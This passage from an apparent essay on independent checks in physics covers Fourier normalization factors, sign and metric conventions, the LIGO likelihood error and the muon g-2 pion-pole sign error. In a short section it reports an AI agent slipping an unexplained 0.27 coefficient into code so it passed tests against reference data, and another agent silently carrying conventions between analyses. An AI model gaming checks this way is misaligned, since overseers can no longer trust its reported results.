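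Unlike a random instrument, a program with a wrong convention prints the same wrong number every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones, and varied evidence regained its advantage. If an unreliable instrument in the example always repeats its first answer, a second reading adds nothing and the ratio for one instrument drops to 1.6, while two instruments still give 2.4. Claveau and Grenier note that variety can still lose in Claveau's model, but only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. So when checking a derivation, rerunning the same program is a poor substitute for writing a different one.

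*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models treat an unreliable instrument as one that provides no relevant information. That assumption is too pessimistic for check code, because a program that misplaces a 2π can still expose a wrong exponent in the derivation.

### Schupbach's test

This suggests judging a check separately for each possible error instead of giving it one overall degree of independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), reaches a similar position from the history of science. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jittering in water. He first suspected their unusual shape, but grains from other plants moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, and this ruled out a vital force in living matter. Physicists eventually traced the motion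 to the molecules of the liquid.

Brown's experiments were far from independent. They shared the water and most other conditions, so a flaw found in one would have been good reason to doubt the others. Schupbach argues that they were valuable anyway, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. If a vital force caused the motion, for example, the mineral dust should have stayed still. On his account, a new check counts if we would expect agreement under the favoured hypothesis and disagreement under a named rival.

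The same idea explains why biologists mistook bacterial mesosomes for real parts of the cell. These bag-shaped structures appeared in early electron micrographs, and more micrographs of samples prepared in the same way could not have tested whether the preparation was creating them. Experiments with other preparation methods showed that it was.

Suppose a physicist has derived T₀ = 2π√(L/g) for the pendulum and wants to use it for a release from 90 degrees. The table lists three possible errors in such a derivation and whether each check would reveal them.

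| Possible error | Program with θ | Program with sin θ | Timing a real pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algebra lost a factor of 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The swing is too wide for the small-angle assumption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Air damping changes the period | No | No | Yes, if the timing is precise enough |

By Schupbach's test, the linearized program's agreement with the formula is evidence that the formula has not lost a factor of 2, because with that error the formula would have given 1.003 seconds while the program printed 2.006. The agreement is not evidence for the small-angle assumption, since the program would have matched the formula whether or not the assumption held. The program with sin θ does test the assumption. Its result contradicts the formula at 90 degrees, and its close match at 7 degrees is evidence that the assumption is good enough at that angle.

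The overall likelihood ratio of 1.8 is therefore an average over very different cases. Agreement nearly rules out an error that only one side makes, but it is no evidence against a shared error. In Schupbach's formula, ruling out a rival explanation helps more when the rival was more plausible and fitted the earlier results better. In the example with half the errors shared, the common source accounts for 1,000 of the 1,006 wrong agreements. A reliable new check without that source would expose those 1,000, and the chance of error after a further match would fall from 12% to less than 0.1%. A new check with the same source would expose none of them.

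The test depends on how closely one compares the numbers. At 30 degrees the exact period is 1.7% longer than T₀, so with a 2% tolerance the formula would pass even when the program uses sin θ. The test also applies only to rivals that someone has named. Schupbach's formula has a separate term for all the others, and a check may not change that term. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the different means are models. Every model of the pendulum leaves something out, and a physicist who never thinks of air damping will not write a program that includes it.

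## Fourier conventions, normalization and factors of 2π

Calculations that use Fourier transforms often contain wrong factors of 2 or 2π. Boyle and Steinhardt (2005), in *Probing the early universe with inflationary gravitational waves*, call erroneous factors of 2 and π "ubiquitous" in their field and blame the many slightly different conventions in use.

### Continuous and discrete transforms

Two parameters, a and b, cover the usual definitions of the continuous transform. In the form given by *Approximating the Analytic Fourier Transform with the Discrete Fourier Transform* (2015), it is

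F(ω) = √(|b| / (2π)^(1−a)) ∫ f(t) e^(ibωt) dt,

and the inverse is

f(t) = √(|b| / (2π)^(1+a)) ∫ F(ω) e^(−ibωt) dω.

The parameter a splits the factors of 2π between the forward and inverse transforms. The magnitude of b determines whether ω is an angular or an ordinary frequency, and the sign of b sets the sign of the exponent.

| a, b | Forward factor | Inverse factor | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
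| 0, −1 | 1/√(2π) | 1/√(2π) | angular |
| 1, −1 | 1 | 1/(2π) | angular |
| 0, −2π | 1 | 1 | ordinary |

The two factors always multiply to |b|/2π, so transforming a function and then transforming it back returns the original whatever a is. A program can therefore pass this popular test and still use a different convention from the formula. Reversing the sign of b swaps F(ω) with F(−ω). For a real signal, this reverses the sign of the phases but does not change |F|², so a check that compares only power spectra cannot detect it.

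According to *A Selection of Distributions and Their Fourier Transforms* (2025), the symmetric and ordinary-frequency transforms differ by a factor of (2π)^(n/2) in n dimensions, which is 2.5 for a time series and 15.7 in three-dimensional space. Language models have made such errors for years. In *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*, Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) show that GPT-4 was off by a factor of 2π when it evaluated an integral over a delta function. Automatic scores that compared its text with a correct derivation still rated the answer highly.

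A numerical Fourier transform replaces the integral with a sum over N samples of f, taken at intervals Δt. By default, NumPy and MATLAB leave the forward sum unscaled and put 1/N in the inverse. FFTW, a widely used C library, applies no factor in either direction, so a forward transform followed by an inverse multiplies the data by N. Laser physicists commonly put 1/N in the forward transform, as *A simple accurate way to model noise-seeded ultrafast nonlinear processes* (2024) does.

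None of these sums includes the grid spacing Δt, which must replace the dt of the continuous transform. Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues (2025) include it, as one over the sampling rate, when they transform gravitational-wave data in *Inference with finite time series II*. For four seconds of data at 2,048 samples per second, the bare sum is 2,048 times the continuous transform, and the sum divided by N is a quarter of it. Errors of that size are easy to notice, but if a program's unit of time is its own step, Δt is 1 and omitting it causes no error until someone changes the step.

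*Tutorial of Fourier and Hankel transforms for ultrafast optics* (2024) advises physicists to keep the transform's constants as symbols throughout a derivation. Once numbers replace them, a π in the result could come from the transform or from ω = 2πν, so a programmer can't tell which factors to change for the discrete version.

### Spectra, fields and states

A power spectral density describes how the variance of a fluctuating quantity is spread over frequency. For a real signal it has the same value at f and −f, so many authors keep only positive frequencies and double the density. *Noise in stimulated Raman scattering measurement* (2019) defines both the two-sided S(f) and the one-sided 2S(f). *A Quantum Description of Wave Dark Matter* (2024) lists a third common convention, based on a complex version of the signal.

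The variance is the integral of the two-sided density over all frequencies, or of the one-sided density over positive frequencies. With angular frequency, df becomes dω/2π. Some papers mix these choices. *Universally Valid Error-Disturbance Relations in Continuous Measurements* (2015), for example, integrates a one-sided density over both positive and negative frequencies and compensates with a factor of 1/2. Anyone who copies the density but forgets the 1/2 will double the variance.

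In three dimensions the measure is usually d³k/(2π)³, and (2π)³ is about 248. Cosmologists define the power spectrum P(k) by setting the average product of two Fourier amplitudes equal to P(k) times a delta function, with or without a factor of (2π)³. *Cosmic Structure Formation in the Non-linear Regime* (2024) includes the factor to match its transform, and notes that a standard review places the 2π factors the other way round. If the definition of P(k) doesn't match the transform convention, the correlation function is no longer simply the transform of P(k). Calculations on a finite grid must also divide out the volume of the box, which *Lattice Simulations of Inflation* (2021) does with a factor of L⁻³.

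The name "power spectrum" is itself ambiguous. *Gravitational waves from first order cosmological phase transitions* (2019) calls |f_k|² the spectral density and k³|f_k|²/2π² the power spectrum. The second is the variance per logarithmic interval of k, and its prefactor comes from the volume of a spherical shell:

4πk² dk/(2π)³ = (k³/2π²) dk/k.

Confusing the two is easier to spot than losing a factor of 2π, because their ratio depends on k, so the error changes the slope of the curve. But the ratio is 1 at k = 2.7, so a check at only that value would pass.

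The fields and states inside these expressions also need a normalization. Boyle and Steinhardt normalize the tensors that describe a gravitational wave's polarization to 2, whereas *Gravitational Waves sourced by Gauge Fields during Inflation* (2025) normalizes them to 1 and warns that mixing the two introduces a factor of 2. Boyle and Steinhardt define their spectrum from the complete wave, so its value doesn't depend on this choice. In particle physics, *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) lists the spinors that describe electrons and similar particles as a hazard for AI agents, because some books normalize them to 2m and others to 1. The choice changes the squared amplitude by a factor of 2m for each incoming or outgoing particle of this kind, and other parts of the formula have to cancel that factor.

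Normalization errors can also enter after a correct calculation. In one problem from *PHYRD*, the model Qwen3.7-Max derived the right oscillation frequencies for a string but reported their sum as its energy. The frequencies were defined with respect to the string's internal time, but the energy was defined with respect to another time coordinate, so the answer lacked a factor of 1/(α′p⁺). A numerical check of the frequencies alone would have missed this error.

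### A particle in a thermal bath

A small particle in a fluid loses speed to friction and gains it from random molecular impacts. With its mass, friction coefficient and temperature all set to 1 (and Boltzmann's constant too), its velocity in one direction obeys the Langevin equation

dv = −v dt + √2 dW.

Here dW is a random kick with mean zero and variance dt. The random force therefore has a two-sided spectral density of 2 at every frequency.

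To find the variance of v, one can transform the equation in ordinary frequency. The time derivative becomes multiplication by 2πif, so the transform of v equals the transform of the force divided by 1 + 2πif. Squaring the sizes gives

S(f) = 2/(1 + (2πf)²),

and integrating over all frequencies gives 2 × (1/2π) × π = 1.

The check code works in the time domain. At each step it replaces v with v − vΔt + √(2Δt) g, where g is a Gaussian random number with variance 1, and at the end it averages v². With Δt = 0.01, the variance settles at 2/(2 − Δt), or 1.005. The random error over ten million steps is about half a percent, so the formula and the program agree.

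Now suppose the physicist, or the AI model, finds the noise strength quoted as 2 and mistakes it for a one-sided value. This is easy to do because the thermal force on a particle has a two-sided density of 2 times friction times temperature, while electrical engineers usually quote the thermal noise of a resistor as 4kTR, which is one-sided. A one-sided strength of 2 corresponds to a two-sided density of 1. The noise amplitude then becomes 1 instead of √2, the derived spectrum becomes 1/(1 + (2πf)²), and its integral is 0.5. The program, which now uses √Δt instead of √(2Δt), prints 0.503.

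The equipartition theorem reveals the error. In thermal equilibrium, the average kinetic energy in each direction is half the temperature, so the variance of v must be 1 in these units. The theorem uses neither a Fourier transform nor a spectral density, so misreading either one can't affect it. The faulty program correctly simulates a particle at half the intended temperature. Its velocity still decorrelates over about one unit of time, and nothing in the output looks odd.

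Another mistake is to integrate over dω instead of dω/2π when the spectrum is written in angular frequency, as 2/(1 + ω²). This gives a variance of 2π, or about 6.28. The table shows how the comparison would turn out with these errors.

| Error | Formula | Program | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.005 | – |
| Noise strength misread by both | 0.5 | 0.503 | No |
| Noise strength misread in the formula only | 0.5 | 1.005 | Yes |
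| 1/2π forgotten in the formula only | 6.28 | 1.005 | Yes |
| 1/2π forgotten by both, when the program sums its own spectrum | 6.28 | 6.31 | No |
| Noise strength misread by both, 1/2π forgotten in the formula | 3.14 | 0.503 | Only the 2π |

The simulation usually reveals the missing 1/2π because it steps through time and never integrates over frequency, so the same mistake can't occur in it. The noise strength is an input that the simulation can't check. If the program computes the variance by Fourier transforming the velocities and summing their spectrum, however, that sum is a frequency integral, and the same 1/2π can be left out there.

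The last row is awkward in practice. The two results differ by a factor of about 2π, which makes the forgotten 1/2π easy to identify. After someone restores it, the formula gives 0.5, and the match looks even more convincing because the check has just caught a real error.

Like misreading a spectrum, mistaking the diffusion coefficient for the square of the noise amplitude gives 0.5. Mathematicians often describe the same noise by this coefficient, which is half the square of the amplitude and equals 1 here, so the mistake also makes the amplitude 1. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) guards against this with a short program that runs each of the book's numerical engines on a case with a known answer, 25/288 + 7.7i. An engine in the halved convention would return four times the real part and twice the imaginary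 part. The known answer comes from separate exact algebra, so the engines can't all pass merely by sharing the wrong convention.

### How the program gets the same factor

In the particle example, the program and the derivation use the same wrong interpretation of the same number. The factor can also be copied from the finished formula into the program.

Calibration can carry an error from the formula into the simulation. A programmer who is unsure about the noise amplitude may adjust it until the simulated spectrum matches the derived one at low frequency. If the formula is too low by a factor of 2, this makes the noise too weak by the same factor, and the simulated variance agrees with the formula only because the noise was fitted to it. The simulation can still test features that weren't fitted, such as how quickly the spectrum falls at high frequency.

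Rescaling a histogram can hide a missing factor of 1/√(2π). Suppose the simulation is correct and the programmer sorts 100,000 velocities into bins of width 0.1. The tallest bin holds about 3,990 of them. Dividing by the number of velocities and by the bin width gives a probability density of 0.399, which matches the peak of the true curve, e^(−v²/2)/√(2π). If the derivation has lost the 1/√(2π), its curve peaks at 1 and clearly doesn't match the histogram. But plotting programs make it easy to scale a histogram so that its tallest bin is also 1, and then the points lie on the wrong curve. Rescaling hides only the error in height, so a wrong variance would still make the curve too narrow or too wide, unless the simulation had the same wrong variance.

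Copying a constant from the derivation is the simplest way for a numerical check to repeat its error, and it requires no adjustment to make the two agree. If the derivation sets the noise strength to 1 and the program imports that value, changing the random seed or the time step will not reveal an error in it. The constant may also come from another project. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026), a study of particle-collision data with OpenAI's Codex, lists "silent convention drift" among the agent's recurring failures, meaning that it can apply the conventions of one analysis to another without saying so.

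Calibration can go wrong even when the reference is sound. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, the agent rebuilding the galaxy-clustering calculation put in a coefficient of 0.27, and its code then passed every test against the established program. The supervising physicist asked what the number corresponded to in the theory. It had no counterpart there and did not appear in the reference program. The agent had tuned its code to the test data. The proper fix was a three-line change that moved one part of the calculation inside an existing integration loop.

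### Published discrepancies

Errors of this kind have been published many times, usually with modest consequences. *Low Vibration Laboratory with a Single-Stage Vibration Isolation for Microscopy Applications* (2018) tells readers to multiply several published figures by 5.9. It then explains the difference between a spectrum and a spectral density, which depend differently on the width of the frequency bins, and describes how to check the calibration experimentally.

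In X-ray astronomy, *Error formulae for the energy-dependent cross-spectrum* (2019) found that an error formula published by Uttley and colleagues in 2014 was too large by a factor of √2. Vaughan and colleagues had obtained the original formula from simulations in 2003, and Wilkinson derived it analytically in 2011, both using samples in time. A series of N samples has only N/2 positive frequencies, and the extra factor arose when the formula was converted from the number of samples to the number of frequencies. The earlier simulations and derivation agreed only on the time version, so their agreement could not reveal the mistake.

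A more serious case affected the analysis of gravitational waves. To estimate the masses and distance of two merging black holes, astronomers in the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA collaboration compare a few seconds of detector data with predicted signals. Before taking the Fourier transform they multiply the data by a window, a function that falls smoothly to zero at both ends. The window removes some of the noise power. If it tapers a fraction α of the data, the fraction of power that remains is

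β = 1 − 5α/8.

Estimating the noise spectrum from windowed data requires a correction for β. The software applied the correction a second time, in the likelihood, the function that measures how well a signal fits the data. This was wrong because the signal lies in the middle of the segment, where the window equals 1 and removes nothing. Talbot and colleagues show that the extra factor raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, which makes the data seem more informative than they are. For α = 0.5, β is 0.6875, so the logarithm of the likelihood is 45% too large and the uncertainty range for a bell-shaped distribution is about 17% too narrow.

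*GWTC-4.0* (2025), the methods paper for the collaboration's catalogue, lists BayesWave, Bilby, LALInference, Parallel Bilby and RIFT as programs with the error. Comparing them with one another could not have exposed it, because all five contained the same factor. Talbot and colleagues conclude that the error affected every single-event analysis the collaboration had published until then.

The collaboration had also tested its software on simulated signals by counting how often the true value fell inside the stated range. This test can reveal the error, but it takes many signals because the error affects only the width of the range, not the best estimate. Talbot and colleagues ran the test on 5,000 simulated signals and found that hundreds are needed to show the bias clearly. People usually run fewer because of the computation required. A more direct test needs only one stretch of data. Dividing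 the noise by its expected size at each frequency should leave fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1. Away from the edges, the standard deviation is 1 without the extra β, but including β would make it 1.21 for α = 0.5.

The effect on published results was smaller than these figures suggest, because most analyses used gentler windows. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) reports that the correction increased the standard deviations in one test of general relativity by 7% for the newest events and 4% for older ones. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) used the correct likelihood for its new events. Descriptions of the error also follow different conventions. The catalogue papers write the faulty likelihood as the correct one raised to the power β, while Talbot and colleagues use the power 1/β, so a programmer has to take the exponent and the definition of β from the same paper.

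Cosmologists made a similar mistake with BOSS, a survey of galaxy positions. The survey covers an irregular region, so its measured power spectrum is the true one blurred by the region's shape, which a window function describes. To compute the spectrum, the user chooses a constant, N_P, and divides by it. *Updated constraints from the effective field theory analysis of BOSS power spectrum* (2022) stresses that any reasonable N_P works if the window function is divided by the same constant.

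Earlier analyses broke this rule. With their values of N_P, the window function should have approached about 0.9 at small separations, but they forced it to 1. This made the predicted spectrum about 11% too high compared with the data, which lowered the fitted strength of the initial density fluctuations by about one standard deviation. The analyses used two different choices of N_P, and some with each choice set the window function to 1.

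The mismatch also affected the debate over early dark energy. Some cosmologists propose that this extra component briefly made up about 10% of the universe's energy, which would help reconcile conflicting measurements of the expansion rate. The faulty normalization gave an upper limit of 5.4% on that share. The correct one gives 8.3%, and the 2022 paper concludes that the BOSS data do not exclude the proposal.

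*The BOSS DR12 Full-Shape Cosmology* (2021) instead measured the galaxies' power spectrum with a method that needs no window function in the comparison with theory, and so no matching N_P. Its results agree closely with those of an analysis of the corrected public data, which gave σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clusters, as 0.733 ± 0.047.

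## Sign and metric conventions, and the muon calculation that two groups got wrong

A sign error, unlike a misplaced 2π, doesn't change the size of a result, so comparing magnitudes can't detect it. In relativistic physics, many sign errors begin with the metric, the rule that combines differences in time and space into a single number.

With the speed of light set to 1, the square of the four-vector (t, x, y, z) is t² − x² − y² − z² in the signature (+−−−) and −t² + x² + y² + z² in the signature (−+++). Switching signatures reverses the sign of every squared four-vector. For a particle with energy E, momentum p and mass m, the squared four-momentum is E² − |p|² = m² in (+−−−) and −E² + |p|² = −m² in (−+++). According to *Metric convention conversion table*, an appendix to a textbook, (+−−−) is now more common in particle phenomenology, and (−+++) predominates in general relativity, string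 theory and formal field theory.

Other signs depend on the sign of the metric. *Notation comparisons*, a set of tables covering several standard textbooks, gives an example from electromagnetism. Physicists choose the sign of the metric, the sign of the electromagnetic field tensor, and the sign used to read the electric field off that tensor. They all agree that the electric field points from high potential to low, so the three signs must multiply to −1. Taking each sign from a different book can therefore reverse the field, even if each book is internally consistent.

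### A mass term with the wrong sign

The Klein-Gordon equation describes a free field φ whose particles have mass m. It consists of a wave operator, written □, and a mass term. In units where Planck's constant is also 1 (more precisely, ħ = 1), the two signatures give:

| Signature | Wave operator □ | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (+−−−) | ∂²/∂t² − ∇² | (□ + m²)φ = 0 |
| (−+++) | −∂²/∂t² + ∇² | (□ − m²)φ = 0 |

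Written out, both equations are ∂²φ/∂t² = ∇²φ − m²φ. A wave with wavenumber k and angular frequency ω satisfies this if ω² = k² + m², which is the usual relation between energy, momentum and mass.

Now suppose that someone takes the wave operator from the first row and remembers the mass term from the second. The equation becomes ∂²φ/∂t² = ∇²φ + m²φ, and the relation becomes

ω² = k² − m².

At k = 0 the frequency is imaginary, and the field grows exponentially instead of oscillating. With m = 1, a uniform field that starts at rest with φ = 1 follows cosh t and reaches 74.2 at t = 5, where the correct value is cos 5, or 0.284. A numerical check that integrates the same mixed-convention equation in small time steps also gives 74.2.

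A test of energy conservation may not catch the error. If the programmer derives the energy from the mixed equation, it is ½(∂φ/∂t)² − ½m²φ² for a uniform field and stays at −0.5 throughout the run. The correct energy, with a plus sign before the mass term, would rise from 0.5 to about 5,500. The growth may not look like a mistake either, because some real theories contain fields with a negative squared mass, such as the Higgs field near its unstable starting point. At short wavelengths the error almost disappears. For k = 10, the mixed equation gives a frequency of 9.95 instead of 10.05.

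What reveals the error is the meaning of ω at k = 0. It is the energy of a particle at rest, which has to be m. (Carrying the signature through both terms as a parameter would also prevent the mixture.)

### The Levi-Civita tensor

A second sign choice concerns the Levi-Civita tensor, ε, which appears in formulas that distinguish a process from its mirror image. It has four indices, each running from 0 to 3, where 0 is time. A component is zero if two of its indices are equal. Otherwise it is +1 or −1, depending on whether putting the indices in the order 0123 takes an even or odd number of swaps.

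Authors have to choose whether ε₀₁₂₃ or ε⁰¹²³ equals +1. They can't both be +1, because raising an index multiplies the component by an entry of the metric, and the four entries multiply to −1 in either signature, so ε⁰¹²³ = −ε₀₁₂₃. *The Hidden M-Group* (2024) sets the lower component to +1, while the documentation of Matchete, a program for particle theory, sets the upper one to +1. In *Pytearcat* (2021), a Python package for tensor algebra, the user chooses the sign of ε₀₁₂₃, but the package then uses the same values for upper and lower indices. *Collection of formulas* lists the conflicting definitions in well-known textbooks with the comment "This ambiguity is a standard source of sign errors!"

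If ε appears once in a formula, using the other book's definition reverses the result. If it appears twice, the choice cancels, but another sign remains. Multiplying ε with lower indices by ε with upper indices, and summing over all index values, gives 24 terms that are not zero. Each is (+1)(−1) or (−1)(+1), so

ε_{μνρσ} ε^{μνρσ} = −24.

This holds in both signatures and for both definitions of ε. In four-dimensional Euclidean space, where all directions have the same sign in the metric, the sum is +24.

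A spacetime calculation can also correctly give +24 if ε is imaginary. *Black Hole Entropy, Special Geometry and Strings* multiplies ε by the imaginary unit i, so a product of two ε tensors gains a factor of i² = −1 and the formula for ordinary space applies. The rest of the calculation must then use the imaginary tensor too. Combining +24 with formulas written for the real tensor reverses the sign of the answer.

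### The muon's magnetic moment

That error affected one of the most precise tests in particle physics. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and it behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength is proportional to a number *g*. Without quantum corrections, *g* would be exactly 2. Physicists measure and predict the small excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. Unknown heavy particles would shift *a* by an amount proportional to the square of the electron's or muon's mass, so the muon is about 40,000 times more sensitive to them than the electron is (Jegerlehner and Nyffeler 2009, *The Muon g-2*).

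*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (2025) divides the prediction into electromagnetic, electroweak and hadronic parts. The hadronic part comes from quarks and is the hardest to calculate. It includes light-by-light scattering, in which photons around the muon scatter off one another by briefly turning into strongly interacting particles. In the largest contribution, the pion pole, two photons merge into a neutral pion, which then turns back into two photons. Each step contributes one factor of ε, so the pion pole contains a product of two ε factors. All light-by-light values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

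In 2001 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory published a measurement of a that differed from some predictions by as much as 2.6 standard deviations. Theorists proposed new particles to explain the gap. The prediction relied on two evaluations of light-by-light scattering, which gave totals of −79 ± 15 and −92 ± 32. Their values for the pion pole alone were even closer, at −57 ± 3 and −59 ± 9.

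### Why both groups trusted a negative value

Hayakawa and Kinoshita's *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* describes how their group had obtained its value. The group wrote down the mathematical expression for the process, then used FORM, a computer algebra program, to simplify the products of matrices in it and extract the magnetic part. A Fortran program then integrated the result numerically by random sampling. With a simple model of how the pion couples to photons, this gave −55.60 ± 0.03.

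Kinoshita had used FORM successfully for electromagnetic corrections to the magnetic moments of the muon and the electron. But as Hayakawa and Kinoshita observe, that success did not guarantee that they were handling the ε tensor correctly.

The second group made a different mistake. Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*, report that they had calculated every contribution twice, independently, within their collaboration. Both calculations had the right sign on paper, but the same sign error was introduced in both when the overall normalization factor was entered into the integration programs. The two programs agreed with each other and with earlier published results, so the group saw no reason to doubt them.

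Two other tests had reassured them. They varied the model of the pion's coupling and found no major problem with the size of the contribution. They also checked whether their low-energy calculation joined smoothly onto the behaviour expected at short distances. The two matched well numerically, even though the pion pole and the quark contribution had opposite signs, which others had argued would spoil the match.

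The two groups could have agreed without a common cause. One sign error arose in computer algebra and the other in transferring a factor to a program, but each multiplied the pion pole by −1. This is the extreme case of independent errors coinciding, since two results that are wrong only in sign always match. The groups may still have influenced each other. Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, note that both had at some stage changed their values, and even the sign, for reasons that were hard to follow. In their own explanations, the groups mention only the technical errors.

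### A calculation with a visible sign

Earlier calculations had moved quickly to numerical methods, so Knecht and Nyffeler did more of the work analytically. They simplified the matrix products with REDUCE, another computer algebra program, and did the integrals over angles by hand. This left an integral over only two variables, the sizes of two photon momenta. The integrand contained weight functions, which were the same for a class of pion models, multiplied by functions that depended on the model.

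The two weight functions that produce nearly all of the result are positive everywhere, and in the simplest models so are the functions that multiply them. The sign of the integral was therefore clear from a graph before anyone computed it. With the same simple model as before, the result was +56, which matched the earlier values in size but had the opposite sign.

Two other calculations disagreed with this one, so Knecht and Nyffeler looked for support in a limit that a different method could reach. If the pion couples to photons as a point, without internal structure, the contribution grows without bound as C ln²Λ, where Λ is the highest momentum included. They varied Λ from 2 to 50 GeV in their numerical integral and found that C was about +0.025.

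Knecht, Nyffeler and colleagues, in *Hadronic light-by-light scattering contribution to the muon g-2*, derived the same coefficient from an effective theory, which describes only the particles that matter at low energy. Its calculation requires an arbitrary reference scale, but the muon's magnetic moment can't depend on that scale. The condition fixes C in terms of two simpler quantities. One comes from a one-loop diagram and also follows from the known electroweak correction to the muon. The other was already known from studies of a neutral pion decaying into an electron and a positron. Together they give

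C = 3 (N/12π)² (m/F)²,

where N = 3 is the number of quark colours, m = 105.66 MeV is the muon's mass and F = 92.4 MeV measures the strength of pion decay. This comes to +0.0248.

The effective theory can't predict the full pion pole, because it contains unknown constants. It was still a good test of the sign, because it avoided the two-loop integral and the earlier negative results would have implied a negative C. Two of its four authors had also written the calculation under test, and both papers defined ε the same way, so the test was not fully independent. Bardeen and de Gouvea later reproduced the coefficient by a separate analytical calculation.

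The first attempt to locate the other groups' errors was less successful. Knecht and Nyffeler found a missing minus sign in a published formula by Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, but it was a misprint in the manuscript and had not affected the program. They could not make a detailed comparison with the other group's calculation because its papers gave no analytical expressions for the intermediate steps.

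### Contracting two tensors in FORM

Hayakawa and Kinoshita found their error by elimination. They first repeated their own calculation and got −55.60 again. They then used their own integration method to evaluate the formula that Knecht and Nyffeler had derived just before integrating, and got +55.60. Both groups had therefore integrated correctly, so the difference in sign must have arisen before the integration.

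Next they used FORM to derive that formula from the same starting point as the other paper, and got the opposite sign. They also tried different projection operators, which pick out the magnetic part of the muon's interaction with a photon. Their own operators and those of Knecht and Nyffeler all gave the same negative value. These repetitions could have exposed a mistake in one of the operators, but not in the processing of the ε tensors, because FORM did that step each time. The remaining difference between the two calculations was that one used FORM and the other used REDUCE.

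So they asked each program to contract two ε tensors. The answer should have been −24. REDUCE gave −24, and FORM gave +24.

The group had tried to tell FORM about the metric with a command that sets three diagonal entries to −1. Vermaseren, Kaneko and colleagues (2018), in *FORM version 4.2 Reference manual*, explain why such a command can fail. The entries apply only when an index has a definite value, such as 1 or 2. FORM normally keeps a repeated index as a symbol and replaces the sum over it with the number of dimensions. Contracting two ε tensors then amounts to

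4⁴ − 6·4³ + 11·4² − 6·4 = 24.

Only the dimension, 4, appears in this sum, so the three values of −1 have no effect. To avoid the problem, Hayakawa and Kinoshita replaced the product of two tensors with the correct 24-term expression, including its overall minus sign, before FORM simplified anything. The pion pole contribution became +55.60 ± 0.03.

This was a clash of conventions more than a bug in FORM. Its designers deliberately left out a metric, and Vermaseren and colleagues warn that contracting two ε tensors can give the wrong sign if the user expects one. In *Pion pole contribution to hadronic light-by-light scattering and muon anomalous magnetic moment*, Blokland, Czarnecki and Melnikov also used FORM but got +56, because they treated its ε tensor as imaginary. They also replaced the numerical integration with an analytical expansion in mass ratios.

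Blokland and colleagues backed up the sign with a physical test. They calculated the contribution to a from a related process, in which a photon near the muon briefly becomes a pion and another photon. This process also involves two factors of ε, and its contribution must be positive because it is proportional to a cross section, which measures how often a reaction happens. They obtained +3.7. A program that mishandled the product of two ε tensors would have given a negative number, so this test could have exposed the FORM error without any other group's calculation.

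### The effect on the comparison with experiment

The correction changed the sign of the pion contribution and also the signs of the contributions from the axial-vector mesons and from the η and η′, two heavier mesons related to the pion. Other parts of the calculation did not contain the error.

| Group | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa and Kinoshita | −79 ± 15 | +90 ± 15 |
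| Bijnens and colleagues | −92 ± 32 | +83 ± 32 |

Each total moved by roughly 170, slightly more than the experimental uncertainty of 160. Hayakawa and Kinoshita put the discrepancy with experiment at 1.6 standard deviations after the correction, down from 2.6. The stated error bars covered uncertainty about the models and the integration, but not this mistake, which shifted the totals by more than eleven times the smaller of the two error bars.

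In his review *Hadronic light-by-light scattering contribution to the muon g-2*, Nyffeler adopted a more cautious total of 80 ± 40. The two groups still disagreed on several smaller contributions, which largely cancelled in the totals, so he added the uncertainties linearly.

In 1985 Kinoshita, Nizic and Okamoto published a pion contribution with the correct, positive sign. According to Hayakawa and Kinoshita, the group's program already mishandled the product of ε tensors, but a second sign error, in the logarithmic term that dominates the result, cancelled the first. When the group corrected the logarithmic term in the 1990s, the first error remained and made the contribution negative. Blokland and colleagues instead call the 1985 calculation correct and attribute the wrong sign to an algebraic mistake in later work. Kinoshita took part in both calculations, and his account identifies the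 individual errors, so it is probably more reliable.

The sign of the pion pole is now settled, but the comparison with experiment has since changed several times. Jegerlehner and Nyffeler found a discrepancy of 3.2 standard deviations in 2009, after problems with the data for another hadronic contribution had shifted the prediction back. Rebhan, Cappiello and colleagues (2026), in *Status of the hadronic light-by-light contribution to the muon g-2*, give the 2025 consensus values as 115.5 ± 9.9 for light-by-light scattering and about +63 for the pion pole. The measured value now exceeds the prediction by 38 ± 63, which is not significant. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) also finds the two compatible, but stresses that two ways of calculating the largest hadronic contribution still disagree.

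The sign of one small light-by-light term, from tensor mesons at low momenta, is still disputed. A simple quark model gives −2.5, while the models that Rebhan and colleagues favour give +8.5. A contraction test can't settle the dispute because the models make different assumptions about how these mesons couple to photons, and no experiment has measured the coupling that reverses the sign.

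## Boundary conditions and model simplifications that both sides inherit

The disagreement over tensor mesons comes from assumptions, so changing the notation won't settle it. Wrong assumptions are generally harder to find than wrong conventions because they don't have to produce an inconsistency. Mixing two Fourier conventions makes a blurred spectral line lose light, and mixing two metric signatures gives a particle at rest an imaginary frequency. But a calculation with the wrong boundary condition is a correct solution of a different problem, so its energies are real, its probabilities add up to one, and its predictions stay the same under a consistent change of conventions.

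### Verification and validation

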